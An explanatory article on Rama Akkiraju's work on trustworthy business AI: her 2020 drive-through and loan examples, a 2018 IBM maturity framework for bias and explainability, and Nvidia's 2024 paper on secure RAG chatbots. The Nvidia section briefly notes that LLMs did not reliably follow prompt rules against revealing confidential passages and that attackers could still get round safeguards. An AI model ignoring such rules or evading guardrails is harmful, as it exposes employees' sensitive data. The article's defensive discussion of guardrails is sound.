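# Rama Akkiraju on trustworthy, fair and explainable AI in business

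## Rama Akkiraju's career and her 2020 account of what businesses need from AI

Rama Akkiraju is a computer scientist and vice president of AI for IT at Nvidia, where she builds AI systems for the company's own workforce. Before that, she spent more than two decades at IBM. For much of her career, she has worked on what a company needs from an AI system before it can rely on the system and take responsibility for the results.

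Nvidia's biography of Akkiraju starts with her work at IBM's research laboratories, where she led projects on decision-support software, electronic marketplaces and semantic web services (online services described so that other programs can find and combine them). She then joined Watson, IBM's family of AI products named after the computer that beat human champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Her team built four Watson services that analyse text. Personality Insights inferred the writer's character traits, Tone Analyzer identified the tone of a message, and the other two detected emotion and sentiment. She also led the effort to extend Watson's speech, language and chatbot services to dozens of languages. IBM (2026) lists her as a 2019 Fellow, the company's highest technical rank. Her last post at IBM, which she still held in February 2022, was chief technology officer of Watson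 AI Operations, a product that helps IT departments manage their systems. At Nvidia she has worked on chatbots that answer employees' questions from company documents. The Female Quotient's recent profile, *Rama Akkiraju*, describes her current project as a company-wide platform for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

Her public record consists of more than 100 co-authored technical papers, podcasts and talks, and guides she helped produce for an industry association. The papers, including a 2018 IBM paper on maturity levels and declared biases, present the shared views of all their co-authors, so her own views are clearest in the interviews. She speaks as someone who makes and sells AI. Her first-hand experience of failed deployments is valuable, but her employers have also offered products to fix such failures.

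### The drive-through example

Akkiraju gave her plainest account of what businesses need from AI in *The Past, Present, and Future of AI Services* (2020), an hour-long conversation with Kirill Eremenko on the SuperDataScience podcast. Eremenko asked what skills a company needs to use Watson. Akkiraju replied that her answer wasn't specific to Watson, and discussed what it takes to get value out of any AI model. A model here is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

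She answered with a story about a fast-food chain that wants software to take orders at the drive-through. The chain needs a speech-to-text model. To build one for general English, she said, a developer needs at least 1,000 hours of audio, and ideally about 2,000, from speakers with many different accents. But drive-through customers call out items from a fixed menu in short phrases, with a dog barking or a child crying in the back of the car. A developer who knows this will train the model on menu words and background noise. Otherwise, the model will transcribe general English well but drive-through orders badly. Akkiraju called this understanding of the task "clarity of purpose" and put it first among six conditions. The other five are time to value, data, skills, tools and infrastructure, and expectations.

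Time to value is the wait between buying a model and getting useful work from it. In her example, the chain runs a trial in 10 or 20 outlets for three to six months. People note each mistake, such as a burger recorded as fries, and the developer retrains the model on the corrections until it handles the local accents and noise. She said these months were an illustration, as some models work almost at once.

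Meeting the data condition takes a lot of work. The chain may have to hire people to speak sample orders, obtain the recordings legally, and then pay others to transcribe them so that the model has correct answers to learn from. Someone has to know who owns the recordings, where they are stored and where they came from. Even a company that already has all the data it needs must put considerable effort into cleaning and organising it.

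Under skills, Akkiraju said the buyer's own staff must be able to study the errors, feed corrections back, and understand the basic terms accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the model flags). She also asked whether people must keep correcting the model forever. "Frankly speaking, we don't know," she said, because so few systems had been in use long enough for their learning to level off. A company that budgets for a six-month trial could therefore end up paying for corrections permanently.

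Tools and infrastructure covers the servers, the expected load and how to store customers' speech without breaking privacy rules. Under expectations, both the customers at the speaker and the managers who bought the system should know that a machine is taking the order and will sometimes get it wrong.

Most of the items on this list are work for the buyer, and very few concern the algorithm. This helps explain why a model that does well in a demonstration can disappoint in a restaurant.

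### How accurate is accurate enough?

Accuracy is the share of a model's outputs that are correct on a stated set of test cases. Akkiraju argued that no seller can promise perfection and that human order-takers also make mistakes, so the buyer has to decide what accuracy is acceptable, such as 90%, 95% or 97%. She pointed out that even at 97%, three in every hundred orders go wrong and leave customers unhappy.

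An outlet with 300 orders a day hands over 9 wrong orders at 97% accuracy and 30 at 90%, if the figure counts whole orders, as hers did. If a supplier's 97% counts single items instead, the chance that a four-item order is fully right is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 89%, assuming independent errors. The table assumes that every order has four items.

| Stated accuracy | Wrong orders a day, counted per order | Four-item orders fully right, counted per item | Wrong orders a day, counted per item |
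|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 66% | 103 |
| 95% | 15 | 81% | 56 |
| 97% | 9 | 89% | 34 |

Real errors are probably not independent. A loud engine, for example, can cause several mistakes in the same order. When mistakes cluster like this, fewer orders are affected, so a model that gets 97% of items right would get between 89% and 97% of four-item orders right. That gap is still wide enough to matter in a contract, so the buyer needs to know whether a percentage refers to items or orders. To get 97% of four-item orders right with independent errors, the model would need about 99.2% accuracy on each item.

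An average can also hide much lower accuracy for one group. Suppose one customer in ten has an accent the model handles badly, and it gets only 70% of their orders right, compared with nearly 98% for everyone else. The overall figure is 95%, which may satisfy the chain. Akkiraju treated accents as a matter of coverage. She said a global bank might need 15 languages, and that the Spanish of Spain differs from that of Mexico or Argentina. But poor coverage of an accent also fits the definition of undesirable bias, a pattern in a model's errors or decisions that disadvantages some people and that its makers did not want.

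### What happened at the drive-through

Akkiraju used the drive-through as an illustration, and by 2020 she worked in IT operations. IBM later tested the idea with McDonald's, which ended the partnership in June 2024 after trying the software in more than 100 restaurants (Morris, 2024, *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*). Customers had posted videos of the system misunderstanding orders. At about the same time, Popeyes in Britain introduced a voice system after a pilot with a reported accuracy of 97%, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*.

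By 2026 the technology had spread widely. Taco Bell had it in more than 890 restaurants by July (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). The burger chain Checkers & Rally's had used it to take over 11 million orders that year by early December, and the share of orders needing staff help had halved since January (PYMNTS, 2026, *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*). McDonald's is trying again with a new voice agent, Archy, which the company says is more than 90% accurate. Its American rollout is due to start in 2027 (PYMNTS, 2026, *McDonald’s Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru*). Chick-fil-A has declined to adopt the technology. Its chief executive regards the conversation at the speaker as part of its hospitality (Sataua, 2026, *Who’s taking your fast-food order?*).

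The best outside measurement is Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), for which anonymous shoppers placed 120 orders at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's outlets reported to use voice AI. They received the right food 90.8% of the time, up from 82.5% a year earlier, compared with 89.3% across all 13 chains in the main study. With 120 visits, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the small lead over ordinary lanes may be chance. The software completed only 77 of the orders from start to finish and took no part in 28. Nearly three in ten shoppers had to repeat something.

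These results support a stronger version of Akkiraju's remark about human order-takers. The shoppers judged the contents of the bag, including kitchen mistakes, and by that measure the industry as a whole falls just below the lowest of her three thresholds. A chain that insisted on 97% would be holding the software to a higher standard than the restaurant as a whole meets.

### The loan example and the need for explanations

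Akkiraju's second example had higher stakes than a wrong side dish, which costs a few dollars. Eremenko had quoted Boston Consulting Group figures showing that 60% of enterprises had an AI strategy in 2020, up from 40% two years before, yet only 10% saw significant financial returns. Akkiraju first blamed hype, since companies had expected more than the models could do. She also said that companies could not trust or explain what they had bought.

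Akkiraju asked listeners to imagine a model that helps a lender decide on loans. The model recommends approving one applicant and rejecting another, but the lender can't explain why when an auditor asks or the rejected applicant disputes the decision. If the model also turns out to treat people unfairly based on race, gender or age, the lender faces legal liability.

Explainability is the ability to say why a model gave a particular output, or how it works in general. Akkiraju described it as showing which variables influenced a prediction, and added "to the extent that it can", a warning that such explanations are partial. An audit also needs to check fairness separately, because a lender could explain exactly how its model reached a refusal and the explanation could reveal discrimination. A lender could also have a model that treats every group alike but that nobody can interpret. Akkiraju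 also asked for transparency about what a model was trained on, what it is for and where it fails. A lender needs this information before it buys a model, while an explanation of a single refusal comes afterwards.

In her account, companies drew back after their first experiments because these things were missing. She voiced their reasoning: "It's unfairly biased. It is a black box system." She mentioned surveys in which most companies named trust and explainability among their main concerns, but said she did not have the numbers, so her explanation rests mainly on her experience with clients. It is plausible for lending, where regulators and courts can demand reasons. It explains much less about a chatbot that failed to earn back its cost. Her first answer, inflated expectations, may account for more of the missing returns.

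She offered an IBM product, OpenScale, as the remedy. A company could bring in a model built anywhere, choose attributes such as gender or age, and test whether the model treated people unfairly based on them. If it did, the platform supplied algorithms to reduce the bias, and the company could then retrain, redeploy and monitor the model. Her diagnosis, that firms had stalled because they lacked mature tools, may be right, but it also led directly to a tool that her employer sold. The test covers only the attributes that someone thinks to select, and the lender must still decide how much unfairness is too much.

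### Who leads, and who is honest about it

Akkiraju expected the division of labour between people and software to shift. In 2020 people mostly led and AI advised them, but she could envision AI leading more of the work with people guiding it. She said this would apply only where suitable, and that "it really depends on the situation". She did not explain how to tell which situations are suitable, but her two examples suggest that it depends on whether someone can notice and correct a mistake. A drive-through customer can do so within seconds, while a refused borrower may never learn that there was a mistake. By 2026 many drive-through lanes worked as she foresaw, with software taking the order and a crew member stepping in when it failed. In the more recent profile by The Female Quotient, she emphasises the human side and calls it a misconception that AI replaces human judgment.

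Near the end of the interview, Akkiraju recommended *Bad Blood*, John Carreyrou's book about Theranos, a company that claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a drop or two of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, was then facing prosecution. Akkiraju's lesson for AI was that sellers must not present a vision as the current product, even when they sincerely believe the product will get there. She had kept to that standard earlier in the interview, when Eremenko told an admiring story about Watson diagnosing a rare cancer that doctors had failed to diagnose. She welcomed the successes, but said that expectations of Watson in healthcare had run high and that "the reality of AI is somewhere else".

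She also recommended the documentary *The Social Dilemma* and a novel about personalised AI that gradually manipulates its users. She did not connect either with the Watson services her own team had built to read personality and emotion, though she had said their purpose was to personalise conversations. When Eremenko suggested, while discussing social media, that the law was not keeping up, she agreed that legislators in every country were far behind the technology. She added that individual self-discipline would matter in the end however much legislators did, and that schools should teach it. In her loan example, by contrast, audits and the threat of liability made companies insist on explanations.

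### The CompTIA council and its guide

Akkiraju told Eremenko that many of her points would soon appear in white papers from CompTIA, an information technology trade association. She was then co-chair of its AI Advisory Council and later became chair. The council's members came from companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google, Intel and Oracle, and CompTIA asked it to find business opportunities and speed up the adoption of AI. CompTIA said an earlier council guide set out more than two dozen factors to weigh before investing, from senior executives' support to managing a model over its lifetime.

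The guide that followed in February 2022, *AI Best Practices for Business Decision Makers and Practitioners*, divides the work between decision makers and practitioners. CompTIA expects decision makers, meaning executives and department heads, to weigh costs against benefits, make the business case to nontechnical colleagues, and see that the company meets its legal obligations and its own data standards. Practitioners are the data scientists and engineers who turn a business problem into a mathematical one and work with the IT department on the tools to run the result. Both groups need to understand the time to value, the term Akkiraju had used for the restaurant trial.

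The split is useful because her six conditions do not say who is responsible for each. The executive should choose between 90% and 97%, since the choice depends on how many unhappy customers the business will accept, but only the practitioner can explain what the percentage measures. In the guide's press release, CompTIA's *New Business Guide Explores Importance of Understanding Key Benefits, Risks* (2022), Akkiraju said that both groups need to know how to use AI and "where and when it makes the most sense". Her advice leaves room for a company to decide against AI, although the council's job was to speed up adoption.

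## The 2018 IBM paper on bias, transparency and the maturity of AI development

Two years before her 2020 interview, Akkiraju and seven colleagues at IBM wrote *Characterizing machine learning process* (Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), a guide for companies that build AI models. They divided the life of a model into eight stages, from setting its goal to running it day to day. They also proposed a maturity framework, a table that grades an organisation's way of working on a scale of levels.

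The paper's maturity levels come from the Capability Maturity Model, a standard for software development that goes back to a 1988 article by Watts Humphrey. At the first of the model's five levels, initial, nobody controls the process. At the repeatable level, firm management of commitments, costs, schedules and changes gives stable results. At the defined level, the organisation has set out its process so that everyone follows it consistently. At the managed level, it measures the process in detail, and at the optimizing level, it can keep improving it.

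Akkiraju and colleagues argued that AI models need their own maturity framework. Ordinary software meets its specification unless it has a defect, but a model may never reach 100% accuracy, however well its developers work. They must also collect and label data, test for fairness and explain outputs. Akkiraju's team had seen companies lose training data when employees got new laptops or servers went out of service, and then have no good way to improve the models already in use.

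### Bias as a failure of goal-setting

Every model relies on statistical patterns in its data, which are biases in a technical sense. At the start of the paper's section on fairness and trust, the authors therefore objected only to undesirable biases, which they blamed on a "lack of discipline in setting proper goals for the AI models".

The paper gives the example of a manager who asks data scientists to build a "world-class" face-recognition model without specifying whose faces it must recognise. A proper goal would list the sexes, age groups, races and ethnicities the model has to cover, using a neutral classification such as the United Nations'. It would also require at least 90% accuracy on named test sets that represent all these groups evenly. The manager's team prepares the test cases first, so the data scientists know what data to collect and everyone can check later complaints against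 an agreed standard.

Companies were making this mistake at the time. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) recount how Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. These faults became known only after the systems were in use. Testing the systems on a balanced data set and checking the results for each group could have revealed them earlier.

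The 90% goal does not require anyone to do so. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photographs from each of four groups, and the model gets 98%, 97%, 95% and 70% of them right. The average is 90%, so the model meets its goal, even though 300 of its 400 mistakes affect the fourth group. Balancing the test set helped, because the average would have been 94% if the fourth group had supplied only a tenth of the photographs, but it did not lower the average enough for the model to fail.

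Setting a threshold for each group fixes this. If every group must reach 90%, the model fails until the fourth group's score rises by 20 points, which would lift the average to 95%. The manager must still choose the groups carefully. Suppose the four groups are lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women, and the last group's score rises only to 85%. Women as a whole then score 91% and darker-skinned people 90%, so the model passes separate thresholds for sex and skin colour even though darker-skinned women are still below 90%. This is why Mitchell and colleagues also asked for results on combined groups.

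Testing combinations of groups takes many photographs. Two sexes, five age bands and five ethnicities make 50 combinations, which would require 50,000 photographs at 1,000 each. With only 100 photographs per combination, a measured accuracy of 90% could be off by about six points either way.

Bias can enter a model even when its goal is well written. In *FactSheets*, a proposal from IBM Research, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) trace unfairness partly to prejudice in the labels, the answers a model learns from. If a bank's loan officers used to reject sound applicants from one neighbourhood, a model trained on their decisions will learn to do the same. If those officers also labelled the test set, it would count the unfair refusals as correct, so thresholds for each group would not expose them. Bias can also appear after release. Arnold and colleagues point out that the data a model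 receives in use may differ from its training data, and that customers may use the model for purposes its makers never intended.

Arnold and colleagues also warn that some definitions of fairness "provably conflict". For example, a perfect lending model might assess two groups of 100 applicants, of whom 60 would repay in one group and 30 in the other. It would approve exactly those people, making no errors in either group but approving one group at twice the rate of the other. To equalise the approval rates, the lender would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. Someone has to choose between equal error rates and equal approval rates before writing the test cases. Akkiraju and colleagues called a specific goal "non-disputable". That is true of whether a model has met the goal, but people can still dispute whether it was the right one.

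### Declared biases and the nutrition label

Few companies have the money and time to collect data that represents everyone, so Akkiraju and colleagues concluded that planning can reduce undesirable bias but not remove it. They therefore argued that declaring a model's biases was more practical than pretending it had none. They compared this to the nutrition label on packaged food, which lets shoppers judge whether a snack is right for them. They conceded that many companies would have little incentive to reveal what went into their models, though regulated industries might require it.

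Akkiraju and her co-authors asked managers to declare the data on which the model was trained, which is not the same as declaring its biases. A buyer could learn that a tenth of the training photographs came from the fourth group and still not know that the model gets 30% of that group wrong. The appendix goes further. At the top level of its row on goal-setting, a company tells clients about known biases and is clear about both what the model is for and what it is not for. But a company at the fourth level could know of a bias and not disclose it. Telling clients about a known fault takes much less work than the automated monitoring also required at the top level, so it would make more sense as a requirement at one of the lower levels.

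Two other proposals for documenting AI appeared in the months before the paper came out in November 2018. Arnold and colleagues first posted their FactSheets proposal in August, and Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, posted theirs for model cards in October. Akkiraju and colleagues cite neither proposal.

| | Akkiraju and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | Arnold and colleagues |
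|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the document | A model | A model | A finished service, which may combine several models |
| Results for each group | Not specified | Yes, including combined groups | Yes, for groups that matter to customers |
| Unsuitable uses | Only at the top maturity level | Yes | Yes |
| Worked examples | None | A smile detector and a detector of toxic comments | Two invented services |

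A model card or a FactSheet for the face-recognition model would show the 70% score. Arnold and colleagues also wanted standard tests, because suppliers who chose their own could pick conditions that made their product look good. Under their scheme, suppliers issue a new version of the sheet whenever the service changes, and they can add test results but not delete them. Declared biases have no such safeguards, so a buyer has to trust the seller to look for faults and report them.

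All these documents depend on someone reading and using them. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that the cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could also use its card to seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. The food comparison has the same weakness, because a person whose face a camera scans usually had no part in choosing the software, unlike a shopper who can refuse the snack.

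### How much explanation a model needs

The third argument is that the use case should decide how much explanation a model must give. A lender has to justify its decisions to auditors, a point Akkiraju repeated in 2020. A company using a model to gauge social media sentiment about its products may not need as much detail. Akkiraju and colleagues wanted the team to settle this before training, because it affects the choice of algorithm. Deep-learning methods often gave the best results by building their own internal representation of the data, but that representation was very hard to explain. A team that learns late that it needs explanations may have to start again with a different kind of model.

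The paper also mentions that nobody fully understands how some medicines work, yet patients take them because they trust their doctors. Akkiraju and colleagues attributed this argument to "some" and left open whether it applies to business. Their own case rests on the contrast between loans and sentiment, and the medicine analogy would be a weaker basis for it. Medicines go through clinical trials before doctors prescribe them, so by analogy a company could leave a model unexplained only if it had comparable evidence that the model worked.

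The rule is sensible, but companies can change how they use a model. A company might buy a sentiment model to study product reviews and later use it to rate its call-centre staff. An employee with a poor rating would then have good reason to ask for an explanation that the model's makers never planned to provide.

### The five levels for bias and transparency

The appendix has nine rows, each assigned to a named role. Two cover bias and transparency. The transparency row is really about explainability, and the paper uses the two words loosely.

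| Level | Undesirable bias | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Unaware of any bias | Unaware that explainability matters |
| 2. Repeatable | Aware only of a set list of explicit biases, such as gender, age and race | Aware that explainability matters |
| 3. Defined | Aware of a broad range of explicit biases, but not of implicit ones | Explains the model in general: its training, algorithms and performance |
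| 4. Managed | Aware of explicit and implicit biases | Also explains single cases by the features that contributed, and adapts explanations to the user |
| 5. Optimizing | Also measures the risk of bias automatically and informs stakeholders | Also lets users question explanations and appeal predictions, and adjusts the model in response |

The first four levels of the bias row cover only what the organisation knows. The fifth adds measuring and reporting, but no level requires the organisation to reduce bias. A company could automatically measure the 30% error rate in the fourth group, report it to everyone concerned, leave the model unchanged and still qualify for the top level. Assessors would also struggle to check the lower levels, since the paper does not define implicit bias or describe how an organisation would prove it was aware of such bias.

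At the top level of the transparency row, users can flag what they think the model has learned wrongly, the company can adjust the model, and users can appeal. An appeal may matter more to a refused borrower than an explanation. But the user of a lending model may be the bank employee, and the row does not give the applicant a right to appeal. Appeals also correct one decision at a time, after the harm, and only for people who suspect a mistake.

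The table also fits poorly with the argument about goals. If bias comes from vague goals, the manager who sets the goals should be responsible for it, and an earlier passage makes that manager responsible for keeping the model free of undesirable bias. But the table in the appendix assigns bias to the AI operations manager. Anyone adopting the framework would have to decide which manager has the authority to stop a release.

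### Drift and misalignment

Akkiraju and colleagues described two ways a model that passes every test at release can still get worse. One is drift, a change in what the model is meant to predict. For example, when customers' tastes change, a recommendation model trained on their old preferences becomes less useful. The remedy is to keep testing on recent data, check whether the old labels are still right, and retrain.

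Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg (2025), in *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality*, found that this kind of decline was common at the travel company Booking.com. In live experiments, they compared models that were in use but had no retraining schedule with simple alternatives. In most cases the simple version did no worse, although the models had beaten such alternatives when they were new. Drift is a likely cause, but there are others. One model that suggested departure airports lost a source of data and began recommending the most popular airport to everyone.

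In the 2018 paper, misalignment means that updates pull a model away from its original goal. In AI safety, the word usually refers to a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The authors imagined a model that judges sentiment in tweets. Customers start using it on transcripts of help line calls, where it makes many mistakes, so the developers retrain it on calls, and it gets worse at tweets.

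An average can also hide a decline. Suppose the model scores 90% on tweets and 70% on calls before retraining, and 86% and 85% afterwards. On a test set with equal numbers of each, accuracy rises from 80% to 85.5%, so the team may think the model has improved even though its original customers get a worse product. Akkiraju and colleagues advised testing each new version against the original goal and keeping old test cases alongside new ones. A separate threshold for tweets would make the decline easy to notice.

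### Limited evidence and a 2025 alternative

Akkiraju and colleagues based their advice on their experience of building large models at IBM. That experience makes the examples credible, but they did not test whether companies at higher levels produce more accurate or fairer models. They printed only a "snippet" of the framework and promised the rest on the company's website. In a shorter conference version, *Characterizing Machine Learning Processes*, Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues (2020) kept the three arguments almost word for word and cut the explanations of drift and misalignment. They added a mnemonic, "RACE your FACTS", for models that are robust, accurate, continuously improving, explainable, fair, accountable, transparent and secure. They still promised the full framework but did not include it.

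The Booking.com framework, which cites the 2018 paper, keeps five levels but applies them to each system separately, since one company can own both excellent and neglected models. Castelli and colleagues check 25 qualities, many with a measurable requirement, such as automated tests that cover at least 80% of the code. The required level depends on a system's importance to the business, with level 1 for an experiment, level 3 for a system with moderate impact and level 5 for a critical one. A system is critical if it is among the busiest third, supports more than four teams or products, brings in over 1% of yearly revenue or has strategic importance.

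Each system also receives a score from 0 to 100. The assessor gives every quality a gap of 0, 1 or 2, where 2 is the worst, and the score is 100 × (1 − total gap ÷ 50). A system with a gap of 2 for fairness and 0 for everything else would therefore score 96, but it could not reach even level 1, because Castelli and colleagues require fairness at every level. Like a threshold for each group of faces, this requirement keeps a good average from hiding a failure.

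To pass the fairness check, the team must have looked for undesired bias and found none. This is stricter than the 2018 bias row, which allows a bias that the company has measured and reported. But a team that looks less carefully is more likely to pass, and the requirement is hard to reconcile with the earlier authors' view that no model is ever fully unbiased.

The 2018 rule on explanations is better for the people affected. Castelli and colleagues require explainability only from level 4, and they define critical systems by traffic and revenue, not harm. Under their definition, a model that decides a few hundred hardship claims a year could count as non-critical and not have to be explainable, while the 2018 approach would start from what the decision means for the claimant. Castelli and colleagues do advise organisations with safety-critical applications to set stricter requirements.

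There is more evidence for this framework than the IBM team had for its own work. Over a two-year rollout, the typical quality score rose and the number of very poor systems fell. One team cut the training time of a critical model from seven hours to less than one with no loss of performance. Systems with high scores also kept their business value better than neglected ones. However, the rising scores mainly show that teams followed the framework. Teams with several machine-learning specialists also had higher scores from the start, so good staff may explain part of the benefit.

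### Maturity ratings in 2026

Two organisations with roots in the original Capability Maturity Model for software have now produced AI versions. One is the Software Engineering Institute, which created the original and developed an AI model with the consulting firm Accenture. The team reviewed more than 100 earlier AI maturity efforts and found that a lack of measurable criteria was one of the main gaps, according to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*. It also surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and tried the model at several large companies. The row on bias in the 2018 IBM paper's maturity framework also lacks measurable criteria.

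The other version, *CMMI AIM* (2026), comes from the CMMI Institute, which runs the successor to the software model. IBM's consulting arm was the founding sponsor of the group that wrote this version. *CMMI AIM* includes fairness, transparency and explainability, and distinguishes AI that assists people from AI that acts under supervision or alone.

In November 2026 the Indian technology company Infosys became the first organisation to reach level 5 of this model, after an assessment that sampled more than 1,000 projects (Lagonsin, 2026, *Infosys first to reach CMMI AI maturity level 5*). The assessor, Benchmarked, had also worked on the pilot programme in which Infosys took part (ISACA, *CMMI Institute launches new AI maturity AIM model*). Infosys reported higher productivity, faster releases and lower costs. It did not publish error rates for different groups of people, so a client buying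 a face-recognition or lending model would still need to ask for them.

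## The 2024 Nvidia paper on accurate and secure company chatbots

The 2018 IBM paper dealt with models that do one narrow job, such as recognising faces or judging the sentiment of a tweet. At Nvidia, Akkiraju's team works with large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write responses to questions and instructions. An LLM picks words that are likely to follow one another, so it can write a fluent but false statement, which researchers call a hallucination. The risk is high with questions about a company's own affairs, because a general-purpose LLM was not trained on the company's internal documents and learns nothing new after training.

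*FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia worked to make three company chatbots accurate and secure. All three use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first finds relevant documents and an LLM then answers from them.

### One question, from search to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system copies documents from places such as SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack, splits them into short passages, labels each with details such as its title and date, and stores them. A careless split can cause a wrong answer. If the rule allowing employees to park overnight is in one passage and the permit requirement is in the next, the chatbot may find the rule without the requirement. One of the paper's remedies is to split documents by section.

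An employee then asks "Can I park overnight in HQ parking lots?", a sample question from the paper. The system rephrases the question to suit the search, perhaps as "overnight parking policy, headquarters", and searches in two ways. A vector search turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, and picks the passages closest to the question. It can match "parking lots" to a page about garages, but the Nvidia team found it weak on the names of people, places and companies, so the system also runs a keyword search to find those.

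Next, the system ranks what it has found. A colleague's Slack message saying overnight parking is fine may match the question better than the official policy does, so the company can give authoritative sources extra weight. The LLM then uses the top passages to answer the question. The system adds links to the source documents and checks the answer against the company's rules before the employee sees it.

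Akkiraju and colleagues identified fifteen control points in this process where developers can improve or worsen the result. Labelling, splitting, rephrasing and ranking had the most effect on answer quality, and all four happen before the LLM writes its answer. Nvidia's 2024 brief for business readers, *Activate Your Data With Custom Generative AI*, promoted RAG as a way to minimise hallucination, but the company's engineers warned that poor tuning at any control point could itself lead to hallucinations.

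### The three chatbots and the five dimensions

| Chatbot | Subject | Approximate number of documents | Access control | Status in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVInfo | Company knowledge in general | 500 million | Yes | Early testing |
| NVHelp | IT help and HR benefits | 2,000 | Yes | In use |
| Scout | Nvidia's public financial results | 4,000 | No | In use |

NVInfo's task was by far the hardest because it had to search more than seven terabytes of material in many formats. The two chatbots already in use searched collections small enough for a team to review by hand. In a 2025 study, Nvidia used employees' feedback to correct NVInfo's mistakes.

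FACTS stands for freshness, architectures, cost, testing and security. Freshness means that the system replaces old passages when, for example, the parking policy changes. For architectures, the team recommended a common platform on which developers can swap LLMs or databases but share the same security and guardrails. Cost covers the price and speed of LLMs, including what teams spend trying out several. Most of the paper's advice on trust falls under testing and security.

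Akkiraju has also argued for a common platform in podcast interviews. "The technology is changing so fast, you have to have flexible architectures," she said in Workato's *Being Adaptable and Rethinking Every Process in the New Era of AI*. On Nvidia's AI Podcast in May 2025, she advised companies to "treat AI like a new layer in the development stack". Nvidia's summary of the episode lists data pipelines, vector databases, security controls and evaluation frameworks among the parts of a company AI system. The LLM is only one part of the system, so a company that buys a better one still has to build or buy the rest. Akkiraju's current platform for AI agents also standardises governance and guardrails across teams, according to The Female Quotient.

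### Trust as content security

Akkiraju and colleagues wrote that building trust requires guardrails for hallucinations, toxicity, fairness, transparency and security. Because all their chatbots were internal, they concentrated on protecting company content and sensitive data. In practice, they treated a chatbot as trustworthy if it answered accurately from company documents and showed employees only what they were allowed to read.

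An internal chatbot can treat people unfairly. NVHelp answers questions about HR benefits, and if it handles an employee's phrasing badly, that employee could miss a deadline or a payment. The team reported no results for separate groups of employees, such as those who write English as a second language.

The paper covers access control, the rules for which employee may read which document, much more thoroughly. Nvidia chose a search product because it could apply each document's existing permissions. These permissions have to be checked before the LLM writes. If a confidential passage reaches the LLM, the only remaining safeguard is an instruction not to repeat it, and the team found such instructions unreliable.

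Access control can't protect a file whose permissions are wrong. Suppose a manager mistakenly shares a salary spreadsheet with the whole company, and nobody notices for years because nobody knows the file's name. If an employee then asks the chatbot what directors earn, it can find the spreadsheet in seconds without breaking any access rule. In a signed statement in the 2024 brief, Akkiraju praised RAG for letting people "chat with the data buried in your enterprise knowledge systems", but some of that data had been safe only because it was hard to find. According to Workato's summary of the podcast interview, the speakers warned that generative AI could expose previously inaccessible data.

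Nvidia responded by classifying documents by sensitivity and excluding sensitive ones from its chatbots. In NVInfo, it also filtered sensitive material during the search and added guardrails. Akkiraju and colleagues advised companies to put their data in order before deployment. This may be the most useful security advice in the paper, since a chatbot makes an old filing mistake much easier to exploit. But a cautious classifier will hide some documents that employees need, and they may conclude that the information doesn't exist.

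The team also recommended sending all requests to outside suppliers' LLMs through one internal gateway. Nvidia's gateway logs each request and response so that auditors can see which company data left the company. Access to the log is restricted, as it should be, because a question about benefits can reveal an illness or a pregnancy. To tell whether the search or the LLM caused a wrong answer, developers also need records of how the system rephrased the question, which passages it found, how it ranked them, and the final instructions it gave the LLM.

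### Guardrails outside the model

A guardrail is a check on a chatbot's input or output that blocks or changes anything that breaks a rule. The team first wrote many of NVInfo's rules into the prompt, the instructions that the LLM receives with each question, but not all LLMs followed them consistently. The team therefore moved the checks outside the model using NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's own software, with one set applied to the question before it reaches the LLM and another to the answer.

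If a rule against giving out employees' home addresses is a line in the prompt, it is one instruction among many, and developers may replace an LLM that follows it with one that doesn't. A separate filter checks every answer for addresses, whichever LLM wrote it. This is especially valuable on a platform built to let developers change LLMs.

Akkiraju and colleagues gave no figures for how often the prompts had failed or how much the new checks helped, and they acknowledged that attackers could still find ways round a chatbot's safeguards. A filter could also miss an address in an unusual format, or block an office address that an employee needs. The advice benefits Nvidia, which sells guardrail software, but the argument for checks outside the model would apply equally to a competitor's product. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Nvidia has since extended the approach to AI agents with OpenShell,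 open-source software that enforces security and privacy rules while the agents run.

### What a citation proves

An LLM that writes its own references can invent them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents, which newer ones have since replaced. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so they had probably never existed. For four of the models, none of the dead links had an archived copy.

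The Nvidia team advises building each citation from the system's record of which document the passage came from, rather than leaving it to the LLM. The link then leads to a real document that the search found.

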